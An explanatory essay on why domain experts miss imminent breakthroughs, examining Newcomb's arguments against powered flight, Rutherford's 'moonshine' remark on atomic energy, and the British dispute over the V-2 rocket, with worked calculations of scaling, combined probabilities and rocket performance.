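# Why domain experts miss imminent breakthroughs

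## What does it mean to miss an imminent breakthrough?

Experts sometimes judge a technical goal impossible, or many decades away, shortly before someone achieves it. On 22 October 1903, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested in the weekly magazine *The Independent* that flight might be one of the problems "with which men can never cope" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*). The Wright brothers made their first powered flight eight weeks later, on 17 December.

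Such statements matter because people act on them. In 1878 gas shares fell when Thomas Edison announced that he was working on an electric lamp, and the British Parliament set up a committee to investigate. The witnesses reassured the gas companies. William Preece, chief engineer of the Post Office, called the plan to divide electric current among many small lamps an "ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. Edison had a lamp burning by the end of 1879. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke told this story in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book on the limits of technical prediction. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) includes its opening chapter.

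### Terms

A domain expert is a person with recognised knowledge of the field in which the goal lies. Newcomb is a doubtful example, because his standing came from astronomy and mathematics, and Clarke thought that he did not understand aerodynamics. Octave Chanute fits the definition, as an engineer whose work influenced the Wrights, according to a note on a reprinted survey from The Popular Science Monthly (1904), and so does Preece on electrical matters.

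A miss is a recorded statement that a goal is impossible or remote, made when the goal was near. The statement must be recorded because we need its date to judge how near the goal was. Many books quote Newcomb as saying in 1902 that flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but Today in Science History knows of no primary source for the remark, so its date is unreliable.

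A breakthrough counts as imminent here if it was reached within five years of the expert's statement. Any such limit is a convention, and this one excludes some famous wrong predictions. In 1926, Professor A. W. Bickerton called a shot at the Moon "basically impossible". The Soviet probe Lunik II hit the Moon 33 years later, so he was wrong but did not miss an imminent breakthrough.

A forecaster can reason well and still miss an imminent breakthrough. Suppose a breakthrough has a one-in-twenty chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. A forecaster who knows this will expect it in about twenty years, and will keep expecting it in about twenty years until it arrives. The chance that it arrives within five years of any such forecast is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If it does, the forecaster will be recorded as having missed an imminent breakthrough, despite knowing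 the exact odds.

The incumbent method is the technique that most specialists in a field use at the time of the statement. An outsider is a person or team without training or a publication record in the field. Some teams are outsiders by method only, such as a group of qualified chemists who apply a technique from statistics to an old chemical problem.

### Forecasts that hold for one method

Much of the trouble with expert forecasts comes from conditions that experts assume but don't state. A method-conditional forecast is one that holds only if people must reach the goal by a particular method.

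Suppose a town cuts ice from a lake every winter and stores it under sawdust. By August 60 per cent of the ice has melted, so summer ice is expensive. The townspeople ask the best ice merchant in the region when August ice will sell at the winter price. He calculates that the loss would have to fall to 10 per cent. Better sheds and sawdust reduce the loss by about one percentage point a year, so he answers that stored ice will not match the winter price for fifty years. He knows his trade and his arithmetic is right. The local newspaper prints "Cheap August ice fifty years away." Three years later a company sets up a compressor and makes ice in August.

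The merchant's forecast was true of stored ice, but the newspaper applied it to all ice, which made it false. Let T(M) be the year in which method M would reach the goal if people kept working at it. The goal arrives in the earliest such year among all the methods that people are pursuing, so it arrives no later than T(M) and may arrive much earlier. A sound forecast for the incumbent method therefore gives a latest date for the goal. Anyone who drops the condition "by this method" mistakes that date for the earliest one.

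The same holds for probabilities. Suppose the merchant correctly gives sawdust a 1 per cent chance of success within five years. If all other methods together have a 20 per cent chance, independent of sawdust's, the chance of cheap August ice within five years is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or about 21 per cent. The merchant's knowledge of sawdust helps him estimate only the 1 per cent. To extend that estimate to the goal as a whole, he must also assume that no other method will succeed sooner, and his experience gives him little help in judging that.

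Sometimes a proof or a law of nature rules out a whole class of methods, and then it is justified to call success by those methods impossible. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), Newcomb compared flight with the ancient problem of trisecting an angle, which mathematicians had proved insoluble. But that proof applies only to constructions with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, and a geometer who may put two marks on the straightedge can trisect any angle.

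Newcomb stated his conditions more carefully than his reputation suggests. In 1901 he declined to answer yes or no, and argued that a machine able to carry one man would need "some new metal or some new force". In the 1906 book version of his 1903 essay, he claimed to have shown only that no combination of known substances, known machinery and known forces would work. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of the 1903 article, fairly described the outlook from his standpoint as "very gloomy". Some years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* was less careful. It said Newcomb had branded the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity", even though it went on to quote the sentence in which he limited his claim to known substances, machinery and forces.

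Restoring the condition clarifies Newcomb's position, but his forecast was still false, because engines, propellers and cloth wings were all known means in 1903. The ice merchant's forecast was true under its condition. A dropped condition therefore explains some misses, but for others we need to explain why the conditional forecast itself was wrong.

### "Impossible", "remote" and "it has not happened"

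People who look back on failed predictions tend to put three different errors in one list.

Bickerton made a claim of impossibility. Such a claim has no date, so a single success at any later time refutes it. If the claim is false, the expert must be wrong about a law, a quantity or an assumption, and a critic can look for the mistake without waiting for the event.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the Second World War, made a different sort of claim to a Senate committee in December 1945. He called an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead "impossible for many years", meaning that it was possible but remote. Only the passage of time could refute this claim, and people can disagree about how many years count as "many". The Soviet Union flew a rocket with that range in 1957. Clarke treated the American decision to neglect such rockets as the greatest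 failure of its kind in history, but twelve years is well outside a five-year limit, and Bush's defenders could say that he was not far off.

Some remarks are too vague to classify. Richard Woolley called space travel "utter bilge" when he arrived in England in 1956 as the new Astronomer Royal, and Sputnik was launched the next year. He could have meant that space travel would never happen, that it would not happen soon or that it was not worth the money.

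The remaining error is disbelief in a success that has already happened. By Clarke's account, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had told the British government that the V-2, the German long-range rocket, was only a propaganda rumour. Newcomb is a milder example. Nearly five years after the Wrights' first flight, *The Limits of Flight* (*Dominion*, 19 October 1908) contrasted the public's belief in great practical progress in the air with his continuing doubt. People make this error because they have not heard the news, do not trust it or do not think it important. It involves no forecasting, so better methods of prediction would not have helped Cherwell, though a reliable witness might have.

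### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke proposed the best-known classification of these mistakes. He divided them into failures of nerve and failures of imagination, with a chapter on each. His definition of failure of nerve is worded the same in the 1962 text and the Millennium edition, which Arsov (2025) excerpts at length in *Quotes*.

A failure of nerve occurs when a person has all the relevant facts and still "cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion". Clarke thought this was the more common failure, and Newcomb was his main example. George Cayley, John Stringfellow, Chanute and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics, but Clarke thought Newcomb lacked the courage to face them.

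Clarke calls a failure of imagination "less blameworthy, and more interesting". It happens when someone reasons correctly from the available facts, but "the really vital facts are still undiscovered" and he does not admit that there may be any. The chapter, in the text given by Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), has two main cases. The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies. Within decades they were doing so with the spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light. The physicist Ernest Rutherford made fun of people who hoped to harness the energy of the atom. The first nuclear chain reaction took place in Chicago in 1942, five years after he died. Clarke drew from such cases his First Law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something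 possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible.

The distinction is useful because it directs attention to what could be known at the time. But "all the relevant facts" can be identified only in hindsight. In 1903 there were the writings of Cayley and Chanute, but also a great deal of writing about machines that never flew, and later readers know which was relevant because the Wrights succeeded. Clarke also made the matter a moral one by calling the failure of nerve a type of cowardice, though some of his own examples look more like technical error. He faulted Bickerton, for instance, for basing his argument on the energy of nitroglycerine when rocket fuels such as kerosene with liquid oxygen hold far more by weight. As for failures of imagination, Clarke admitted that nobody could have imagined the spectroscope, which leaves Comte at fault only for having said "never".

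Clarke did not keep to his definition, either. In a later article on life in the year 2001, he used "failure of imagination" for a Post Office engineer's claim that Britain had no need of the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer knew the telephone worked but misjudged the demand for it, which is a separate question from whether a goal is within reach.

Clarke's material also has a selection effect, because he collected cases that fit his conclusion. A book like his leaves out the scientists who said "impossible" and were right. Newcomb recalled in 1901 that Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and bombard the skies with dynamite to make rain, and that the public had ridiculed the scientists who thought, correctly, that this was absurd. The First Law may still be true, but a list of failed predictions cannot establish it.

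### Three explanations and a test

Clarke's scheme treats the vital facts as either available or undiscovered, which leaves out facts that somebody has discovered and kept secret. Secrecy is one of three explanations that recur in accounts of missed breakthroughs. According to this explanation, the decisive work was hidden, so even a good judge of the public evidence could not know how far the best-informed project had got. The second explanation is that the experts judged the goal by an established method that had stalled. The third emphasizes outsiders, who brought in a method that the specialists did not use or did not take seriously.

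More than one of these can be true of the same case, but each runs into trouble with particular facts. Secrecy explains little if the decisive results were already in print when the expert spoke. If the winning team used the incumbent method, then its stalling cannot be the reason for the surprise. The outsider account fails where the winners turn out to have had long careers in the field. To find out, one needs four things about each statement:

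Whether an expert's prediction counts as missing an imminent breakthrough depends on when the expert made it, what was public on that date, what the expert had been told privately, and which method the expert assumed.

Whether an expert missed a breakthrough can depend on the date of the judgment to within months. In May 1945 Cherwell argued in the House of Lords that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel, leaving a negligible payload, and let his listeners conclude that such a weapon was impracticable. Clarke granted that this was true that spring. By the summer the atomic bomb had made a small payload worth sending.

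Even dating a claim can take a lot of work, as Newcomb's case shows. His most famous sentence, about known substances, known machinery and known forces, appears in an essay in his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, which Project Gutenberg reproduces. In the preface, Newcomb explained that he had taken the essay mainly from *The Independent* and partly from *McClure's*. The sentence is not in the *McClure's* article, so he either published it in *The Independent* eight weeks before the flight or added it afterwards, which would be much stranger. He did change other passages. In 1903 he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird, but by 1906 he called this only "not impossible". The passage on how an aeroplane could ever stop, which Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes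 from the 1903 article, also differs slightly in the book.

The public evidence in October 1903 was mixed. Cayley's and Chanute's work was in print, but Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had just failed to launch his flying machine from a barge. Newcomb assumed a machine of steel, cloth and wire, driven by electricity or steam.

What he had heard privately is the hardest part to establish, as is usual, because people seldom record that they haven't heard something. The essay mentions Langley, the inventor Hiram Maxim and Alexander Graham Bell, but not the Wrights, even in the 1906 reprint.

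## How did correct physics lead Newcomb and Rutherford to wrong expectations?

Newcomb used geometry to argue against flight, noting that a larger machine has more weight for each square foot of wing. Engineers still use this rule, but it does not support his conclusion.

### The rule about size

In 1901 Newcomb compared two imaginary flying machines of the same design, one twice as large in every dimension. Volume grows as the cube of length, so the larger machine weighs eight times as much. Surface area grows as the square, so it has only four times the wing area, and each square foot of wing must support twice as much weight. He thought a larger engine would not make up the difference, because doubling an engine's dimensions gives more than four times the power but less than eight. The builder could save weight by keeping the wings as thin as before, but then they would be too weak.

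Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to fly. A watchmaker would build it, and it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect". Animals seemed to confirm this. Most fliers are small insects, and the largest is the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a large meal. For a machine that could carry a man, he wanted a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and one millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board.

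In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science*, Newcomb gave the example of an inventor who makes a flyer that fits into a watch-case and can carry a button, then doubles every dimension. The new machine weighs eight times as much, but the air can hold up only four times the old total weight, so it carries two or three buttons and certainly no more than four.

If the machine weighs m and the button b, the small machine lifts m + b. A copy s times as large in every dimension lifts s²(m + b) but weighs s³m, so it can't leave the ground once s exceeds 1 + b/m. If the button weighs twice as much as the machine, a copy three times the original size can only just lift itself. By this reasoning, there was no hope of building a flying machine that could carry a man.

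### Where the argument fails

Newcomb compared the two machines at the same speed. The lift on a wing is ½ρV²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Doubling the machine's size multiplies its weight by eight but S by only four, so the larger copy can fly if V² doubles, which means flying √2, or about 1.4, times as fast.

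The extra speed requires extra power. Power is air resistance multiplied by speed, and for two machines of the same shape at the same angle, the resistance is roughly the same fraction of the weight. The power needed per pound therefore also rises by a factor of about 1.4, and the total power by 8 × 1.4, or about 11. An engine whose power grows less than eightfold will fall short, so Newcomb was right that a builder can't enlarge one design indefinitely. But the power needed per pound grows only with the square root of size. A machine forty feet across is 80 times as wide as a six-inch model, so each square foot of its wing carries 80 times the load, though it needs only about nine times the power per pound.

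Newcomb knew that speed increases lift, and he explained in the same essay that a plane at any given inclination will "bear any required weight" at some calculable speed. He used this fact when he discussed landing but ignored it when he compared sizes.

The Wright Flyer of 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing. Its petrol engine gave about 12 horsepower, and it flew at about 30 miles an hour. The table compares it with an exact copy twice the size, whose figures are calculated from the rules above.

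| | Wright Flyer, 1903 | Exact copy, twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| Wing area (square feet) | 510 | 2,040 |
| Weight with load (pounds) | 750 | 6,000 |
| Weight per square foot of wing (pounds) | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Flying speed (miles per hour) | 30 | 42 |
| Engine power (horsepower) | 12 | 136 |
| Weight per horsepower (pounds) | 62 | 44 |

Nobody could have built the larger machine in 1903, mainly because there was no engine for it. Fifteen years later, the British Handley Page O/400 bomber weighed more than 13,000 pounds fully loaded.

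The Flyer had little power to spare. If the air resistance was about a seventh of the weight, which is plausible for a machine with so many struts and wires, the propellers had to supply about 107 pounds of thrust at 44 feet per second. That took about 8.6 of the engine's 12 horsepower, before losses in the chains and propellers.

Newcomb's most important omission was probably the engine. In the later essay he considered "the power of electricity or steam" but not petrol, although petrol cars were already on the roads. In *Re: Newcomb's paper*, a message to a physics mailing list, Beaty (1999) recalled an article that called the light petrol engine Newcomb's main omission. According to this article, correcting his other mistakes would have shown that even an efficient steam engine could power a flying machine. Beaty gave no reference, so this is weak evidence. But Langley had flown a steam-driven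 model of about 25 pounds for more than half a mile in May 1896, five years before Newcomb predicted that the first flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

Newcomb was also wrong to demand a new metal. His sheet, with a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, would weigh about 1.1 tonnes in aluminium, close to his limit. The difficulty was stiffness, which a builder can get from the shape of a structure as well as from its material. The Wrights set two light cloth-covered wings about six feet apart and joined them with struts and diagonal wires, as in a bridge. The stiffness of such a frame grows with the square of the distance between the two layers. Chanute, who had built railway bridges, had used the same bracing on a glider in 1896.

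Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could escape Newcomb's rule by combining many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb accepted this and said the rule applied only to machines "on the same model throughout", but he doubted that anyone could combine the forces of ten thousand watch-sized flyers. Builders could also escape the rule by changing the proportions, bracing and engine as the size increased. The rule still applies to a builder who enlarges a working model without such changes. Langley's full-sized machine of 1903 was roughly a fourfold enlargement of his successful models, and it fell into the river twice. Langley blamed the launching gear, but some later engineers have blamed the weakness of the wings.

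### Speed and landing

Newcomb's other main objection was that an aeroplane needs speed to stay up. He considered a plane ten feet square, tilted so that one edge was two or three per cent higher than the other, and thought it could carry a man at no more than a few hundred feet per second. He then asked how the owner was "ever going to stop". If he slows down, he begins to fall, and if he tilts the wing further to compensate, the air resistance increases. Newcomb thought no inventor had yet dealt with this problem, even on paper, and that the only hope came from birds, whose wings had a flexibility no mechanism could match.

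A wing of moderate size answers this objection, which seems to rule out speed as a solution to the scaling argument. If a large machine can fly only by going faster, and a fast machine can't land, then a large machine is useless. In 1901 Newcomb imagined a wing of 400 square metres (about 4,300 square feet), which was far too large to build. In the later essay he imagined one of 100 square feet, which needed a frightening speed. The Wrights used 510 square feet, small enough to brace with wood and wire and large enough to fly at 44 feet per second.

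An aeroplane can also land without stopping in the air. It touches down at its lowest flying speed, and then the ground supports its weight and friction stops it. Landing into the wind makes this easier by reducing the aeroplane's speed over the ground. On the Flyer's first flight, Orville Wright covered 120 feet in 12 seconds against a strong wind, so his ground speed averaged only about 7 miles an hour.

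Newcomb also thought that any engine failure would be "necessarily fatal", but a pilot whose engine stops can keep up his speed by descending. If the resistance is a seventh of the weight, he travels about seven feet forward for each foot of height he loses. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made many glides from hills in the 1890s with no engine, though a crash killed him in 1896.

Size had the opposite effect on airships, and Newcomb's forecast for them was much better. An airship's lift grows as the cube of its length but its resistance only as the square, so large airships have the advantage. Newcomb suggested that one at least 200 feet across and four or five times as long might outrun the fastest Atlantic liner. The *Hindenburg*, which carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, was 804 feet long, 135 feet across and much faster than any liner.

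The date on which Newcomb was proved wrong depends on which claim one tests. His best-known sentence denied only that men could fly "long distances" in a practicable machine, so the flights of 17 December 1903, the longest of which was 852 feet, did not disprove it. Wilbur Wright's 24-mile flight in October 1905 did, although the brothers were by then avoiding publicity. The sentence was therefore disproved two years later if it dates from 1903, and was already false if Newcomb wrote it for the 1906 book.

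### Rutherford and the proton beam

Rutherford's remark about atomic energy was sound for the method he was discussing. On 11 September 1933 he opened a discussion of atomic transmutation, the changing of one element into another, at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the report in the next day's *Times*. Rutherford granted that a reaction might release much more energy than the proton that caused it, but said that on average "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He called it "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that people who hoped to get power from "the transformation of the atoms" were "talking moonshine". He added that the subject was still scientifically interesting for what it revealed about atoms.

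Reports of Rutherford's remark differ in ways that affect its meaning. *Atomic Transmutation* (*Nature*, 1933) has "the merest moonshine" and calls the remark a timely warning. Today in Science History has him call the energy "a very poor kind of thing". Another circulating version has him speak only of present means and present knowledge. In the *Times* version, "in this way" limits one sentence to the method under discussion, but the sentence about moonshine covers the transformation of atoms in general, so a reader could fairly apply the remark to that method alone or to any method.

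The news agencies left out the limit. Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian in New Zealand printed a cable, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), which reported that experiments had shown hopes of releasing "the mighty energy of nature" to be moonshine and that scientists had split the atom into at least eighty constituents. Rutherford was probably referring to the eighty-odd chemical elements, which appear in the *Nature* report.

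The method was the proton beam. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked under Rutherford at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, had built an apparatus that gave protons energies of up to 700 kiloelectronvolts. *Atomic Transmutation* reports that they fired these protons at light elements, and that a lithium nucleus that captured one broke into two alpha particles (helium nuclei). A popular newspaper, *Reynolds's*, celebrated the two men on its front page, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*.

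Each lithium reaction releases about 17 million electronvolts, while the proton brings in at most 0.7 million, so about one proton in 24 would have to cause a reaction to recover the energy put into the beam. But because protons are electrically charged, nuclei repel them and the electrons in the target slow them down, so nearly all of them lose their energy as heat without reaching a nucleus. If one in a million caused a reaction, which is probably generous for that apparatus, the reactions would return about one part in 40,000 of the beam's energy. Better equipment could not fix this, because the losses come from the protons' charge. Backreaction compares the scheme with making antimatter in a particle accelerator to fuel an engine.

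### Szilard and the neutron

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled from Germany to London, took the remark as a general claim. In a memoir headed *England 1933-1938*, he remembered it as a statement about the "large scale liberation of atomic energy". He was thinking about it on a walk through London that autumn when he saw how a chain reaction might work. The memoir gives no exact date, but Richard Rhodes, in a passage quoted by Nuclear Secrecy Blog, dated the walk to Tuesday 12 September, the day the *Times* report appeared.

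Szilard's idea was to find an element that neutrons could split and that "would emit two neutrons when it absorbed one neutron", as quoted in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*. A large enough mass of such an element could sustain a reaction by itself. The neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it and electrons hardly slow it.

The more important difference from a beam is that each reaction can set off others. If the neutrons from one reaction cause k further reactions on average, one initial reaction leads to 1 + k + k² + … reactions in all. When k is less than 1, this sum is 1/(1 − k), which gives 2 reactions when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. In a proton beam k is zero, so the experimenter has to supply the energy to start every reaction. Rutherford's objection to beams therefore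 does not apply to a chain reaction.

Szilard did not know which element would work. The historian Weart writes that the idea seemed much closer in 1934, when Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot showed that bombardment could make ordinary elements radioactive. Szilard tried beryllium, according to a colleague's recollection on Web of Stories. A beryllium nucleus holds its last neutron very loosely, and the atomic weights then available were so inaccurate that Szilard thought this neutron was not bound at all. The experiments failed. The right element was uranium, whose nucleus splits into two large pieces when it absorbs a neutron. No one knew of this process, called fission, until the end of 1938.

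Bernstein (1987) notes in *Leo Szilard giving peace a chance in the nuclear age* that Szilard's idea came five years before the discovery of fission and nine years before the first self-sustaining reaction. Rutherford's remark therefore fails the five-year test for missing an imminent breakthrough. Nothing he said on the subject could meet it, because he died in October 1937, five years and six weeks before the Chicago reactor first ran in December 1942.

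### Did Rutherford believe it?

The historian of science John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford took atomic energy more seriously than he admitted. In Jenkin's account, summarised and quoted by Backreaction, Rutherford knew there might be ways to release it, especially with neutrons, and his public dismissals were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon.

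Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that during the First World War Rutherford compared the energy in a pound of radium to that in 100 million pounds of coal. He did not want anyone to learn how to release that energy faster while nations still went to war. By the 1930s he knew that a plentiful supply of neutrons would allow a vast and rapid release of energy.

Other evidence suggests that Rutherford's doubts were sincere. Cockcroft, who worked with him, remembered him in *The Early Days of the Canadian and British Atomic Energy Projects* as sceptical about releasing atomic energy throughout his time at the Cavendish. Rutherford also knew of no source that could supply enough neutrons. In the Leicester talk itself, according to *Atomic Transmutation*, he called the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research", which would be odd if he wanted to draw attention away from it.

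Rutherford's public statements can't establish whether he was sincere, because a sincere sceptic and a man hiding his fears would have said much the same thing. His wartime unease is also inconclusive, since people can dread something they consider unlikely. It seems most likely that he meant what he said about beams and thought the neutron route possible but unpromising. Still, Jenkin's argument is a useful warning about all recorded expert predictions, because they show only what the experts were willing to say.

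Rutherford had himself faced expert disbelief. According to *Atomic Transmutation*, Lord Kelvin still did not accept the evidence for transmutation in 1907. When the physicist Oliver Lodge suggested in a letter to *The Times* that reading Rutherford's book would change Kelvin's mind, Kelvin replied that he had read it and remained unconvinced.

### Adding up the routes

Like the ice merchant's forecast, Rutherford's judgment of beams covered only one route to the goal. Suppose that the incumbent method has a 2 per cent chance of success within some period, and that ten other routes, independent of it and of each other, have a 3 per cent chance each. The goal stays out of reach only if all eleven fail:

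1 − (0.98 × 0.97¹⁰) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.737) ≈ 0.28

The chance that at least one method will succeed is about 28 per cent. A specialist in the established method can be right that it has a 2 per cent chance, and that each alternative will probably fail, even though the overall chance of success is fourteen times as high as his own method's.

The calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent, which is hard to justify because they often need the same thing. Every design for a powered aeroplane needed a light engine, and every version of Szilard's scheme needed an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. Suppose that all ten alternatives depend on one unknown fact, which has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 30 per cent chance of working, and otherwise none can work. Each route still has a 3 per cent chance overall, but the chance that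 at least one of the ten succeeds drops from 26 per cent to under 10, and the total drops from 28 per cent to about 12. If the ten routes always succeed or fail together, the total is about 5 per cent.

One mistake can also spoil a forecaster's estimates for several routes to the same goal. Newcomb considered alternatives to the aeroplane, including balloons, a helicopter with two sets of sails turning in opposite directions, and even control over gravity. But he applied the same rule about size to every machine that relies on air resistance for support, so one mistake about speed spoiled several estimates. A forecaster who relies on one such rule should allow for having misapplied it. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that, and the goal would then have an even chance of being reached, this alone adds 5 percentage points to the estimated chance of success.

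The number of routes is just as uncertain, since there is no natural way to count them. A biplane and a monoplane might be two routes or one. With 50 independent routes at 3 per cent each, the chance of at least one success is 78 per cent, and with 100 it is 95 per cent. An enthusiast can therefore reach almost any figure by splitting one idea into many variants and giving each the full 3 per cent. Splitting a route into five variants should leave their combined chance at 3 per cent.

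A similar problem is that people find it hard to tell 3 per cent from 0.3 per cent, and a cautious person may put down 3 per cent for any idea they can't rule out. If the true figure for each of the ten routes is 0.3 per cent, the total is about 5 per cent instead of 28. The formula can even give a sizeable chance to something impossible. With ten designs for a perpetual motion machine at 3 per cent each, it gives a combined chance of 26 per cent, although the conservation of energy rules out all of them. The same is true of ten ways of making rain with dynamite, if Newcomb was right to compare the attempt with raising the tide in New York Harbor by blowing up the water.

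Sceptics can misuse the multiplication of probabilities too. Newcomb listed five things that a flying machine would need: a strong enough wing, a light enough engine, sound propellers, a way to land and a way to survive a breakdown. If each has an even chance, the chance of getting them all is about 3 per cent. But if there are three independent ways to meet each need, each with an even chance, the figure rises to about 51 per cent. Here too the estimate depends on how many alternatives the forecaster has thought of.

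A list of possible routes to a breakthrough can leave out the one that works. In September 1933 a well-informed physicist could have listed protons, alpha particles, heavy hydrogen and neutrons as possible ways to release atomic energy, but not the fission of uranium, which nobody had yet proposed.

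## Why did engineers judge rockets and jet engines by the machines they knew?

Ten years after Rutherford's talk in Leicester, British scientists had to judge whether Germany was building a rocket that could reach London. They calculated how such a rocket would perform if it burned cordite, the standard propellant for guns, and correctly concluded that it would be too heavy. But the German rocket burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. The scientists had overlooked liquid fuel, which British engineers were already testing.

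### The dispute over the V-2

Britain gathered evidence of German rockets gradually. In May 1942 a British pilot on his way to another target photographed large building works at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. In March 1943 hidden microphones picked up a captured German general telling another that he had seen big rockets in Germany. The government put Duncan Sandys, a junior minister and Churchill's son-in-law, in charge of an inquiry, and in June new photographs showed objects about 38 feet long on road vehicles.

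An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare tells the story in detail. It relies on the memoirs of R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the air force, and on a book by David Irving, a writer later discredited for denying the Holocaust. Its account of who knew what therefore calls for some caution, but anyone can check the engineering.

According to this article, everyone at first assumed that a rocket would use solid fuel. A solid-fuel rocket burns its charge inside its own body, so the whole casing has to hold the pressure. For objects as large as those in the photographs, the steel casing would be two inches thick and weigh about 20 tons, and the complete rocket would weigh about 40 tons. Lord Cherwell used these figures to argue that the objects could not be rockets, and Alwyn Crow, who directed British rocket development, agreed. A subcommittee that included both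 men reported that no single-stage rocket could reach London.

Cherwell also took the photographs as evidence that there was no rocket. As another article on Weapons and Warfare reconstructs his argument, so heavy a rocket would need a huge gun or ramp to launch it, and the photographs showed neither. He had considered liquid fuel but dismissed it because he thought nobody could control the flow of gases.

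Isaac Lubbock, an engineer at the oil company Shell, had already built a liquid-fuel motor. In 1941 the Ministry of Supply had hired Shell to develop rockets to help heavy aircraft take off. Cordite was scarce, so the contract ruled it out, and Lubbock chose aviation fuel and oxygen. Crow watched one of these motors fire in May 1943 but did not tell Sandys's group. The group learned of the work only in late September because departments kept their secrets from one another. On 25 October Lubbock explained his motor at a meeting Churchill had called. The advisers recalculated the rocket's weight and got about 12 tons.

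The first *Weapons and Warfare* article claims that all objections then collapsed, but it also reports that Cherwell still predicted the rocket would turn out to be a "mare's nest". He refused to believe in the rocket because he had the wrong fuel in mind. The Germans had already flown a V-2 successfully in October 1942, a year before the meeting. The first V-2 to hit London fell on Chiswick on 8 September 1944 and killed three people.

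### How the casing decides the result

A rocket that had to overcome neither gravity nor air resistance would gain a speed of

v = c × ln(m₀/m₁)

where c is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the weight at launch, m₁ the weight when the fuel runs out, and ln the natural logarithm. W. G. A. Perring of the Royal Aircraft Establishment described captured V-2s to British engineers a year after the first attack, and *The Mechanism of the German Rocket Bomb (“V2”)* (1945) gives the necessary figures. The rocket weighed about 28,000 pounds at launch, of which 19,000 pounds was fuel, so 9,000 pounds remained at the end. (Perring also gave a final weight of 6,000 to 7,000 pounds, which does not fit his other figures.) The exhaust left at about 7,000 feet per second.

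The table compares the V-2 with the cordite rocket that the British imagined. It uses the 20-ton casing and 40-ton total from *Weapons and Warfare* and assumes a one-ton warhead. It also assumes the same exhaust speed for cordite as for the V-2's fuel, which favors cordite.

| | V-2 | Imagined cordite rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at launch (tons) | 12.5 | 40 |
| Fuel (tons) | 8.5 | 19 |
| Everything else (tons) | 4 | 21 |
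| Launch weight divided by final weight | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Speed without gravity or air (feet per second) | 7,900 | 4,500 |

Gravity and air resistance reduced the V-2's actual speed by 2,900 feet per second, to about 5,000. If the cordite rocket had lost only half as much, it would have flown about 55 miles, but the nearest part of the French coast is about 90 miles from London.

A smaller warhead would hardly have helped. If the casing weighs as much as the fuel, the launch weight can never be more than twice the final weight, even with no warhead at all, and the speed cannot exceed 7,000 × ln 2, or about 4,900 feet per second. Nor would a larger rocket have helped. A cylinder of radius r that holds gas at pressure p needs a wall of thickness pr/σ, where σ is the stress that the metal can safely bear. The weight of the wall therefore grows as r², and so does the weight of fuel inside it, which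 leaves their ratio the same at every size:

casing weight ÷ fuel weight = 2pρₛ/(σρ_f)

Here ρₛ is the density of the steel and ρ_f is the weight of fuel per unit of space inside the casing.

Liquid fuel lowered p, the pressure that the fuel container had to hold. In the V-2 only the combustion chamber, about three feet across, had to hold burning gas at 20 atmospheres. A steam turbine of 500 to 600 horsepower drove pumps that forced the fuel into the chamber, so the tanks needed a pressure of only about one and a half atmospheres. When someone in the audience asked why the Germans had not left out the pumps and put the tanks under full pressure, Perring replied that the tanks would have weighed far too much. By the formula above, a tank wall of the same metal would have been about 13 times as heavy.

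Historical accounts disagree about the main issue in the 1943 argument. According to Phillips (2024), in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*, it was the weight of the warhead, not the range. The *Weapons and Warfare* account puts the range first. The two are hard to separate because a heavier warhead raises m₁ and so shortens the rocket's range.

Even Sandys, who believed in the rocket, partly misunderstood how it could work. In *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, Sandys (1943) thought that a range of 200 miles was "by no means impossible" if the Germans had a new fuel with a very high energy content. He also expected railways to serve the launching sites. But the V-2's alcohol had a low energy content, and the Germans had diluted it with water to keep the engine cool. Most of the rocket's advantage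 came from its light tanks, and a crew could launch it from a road.

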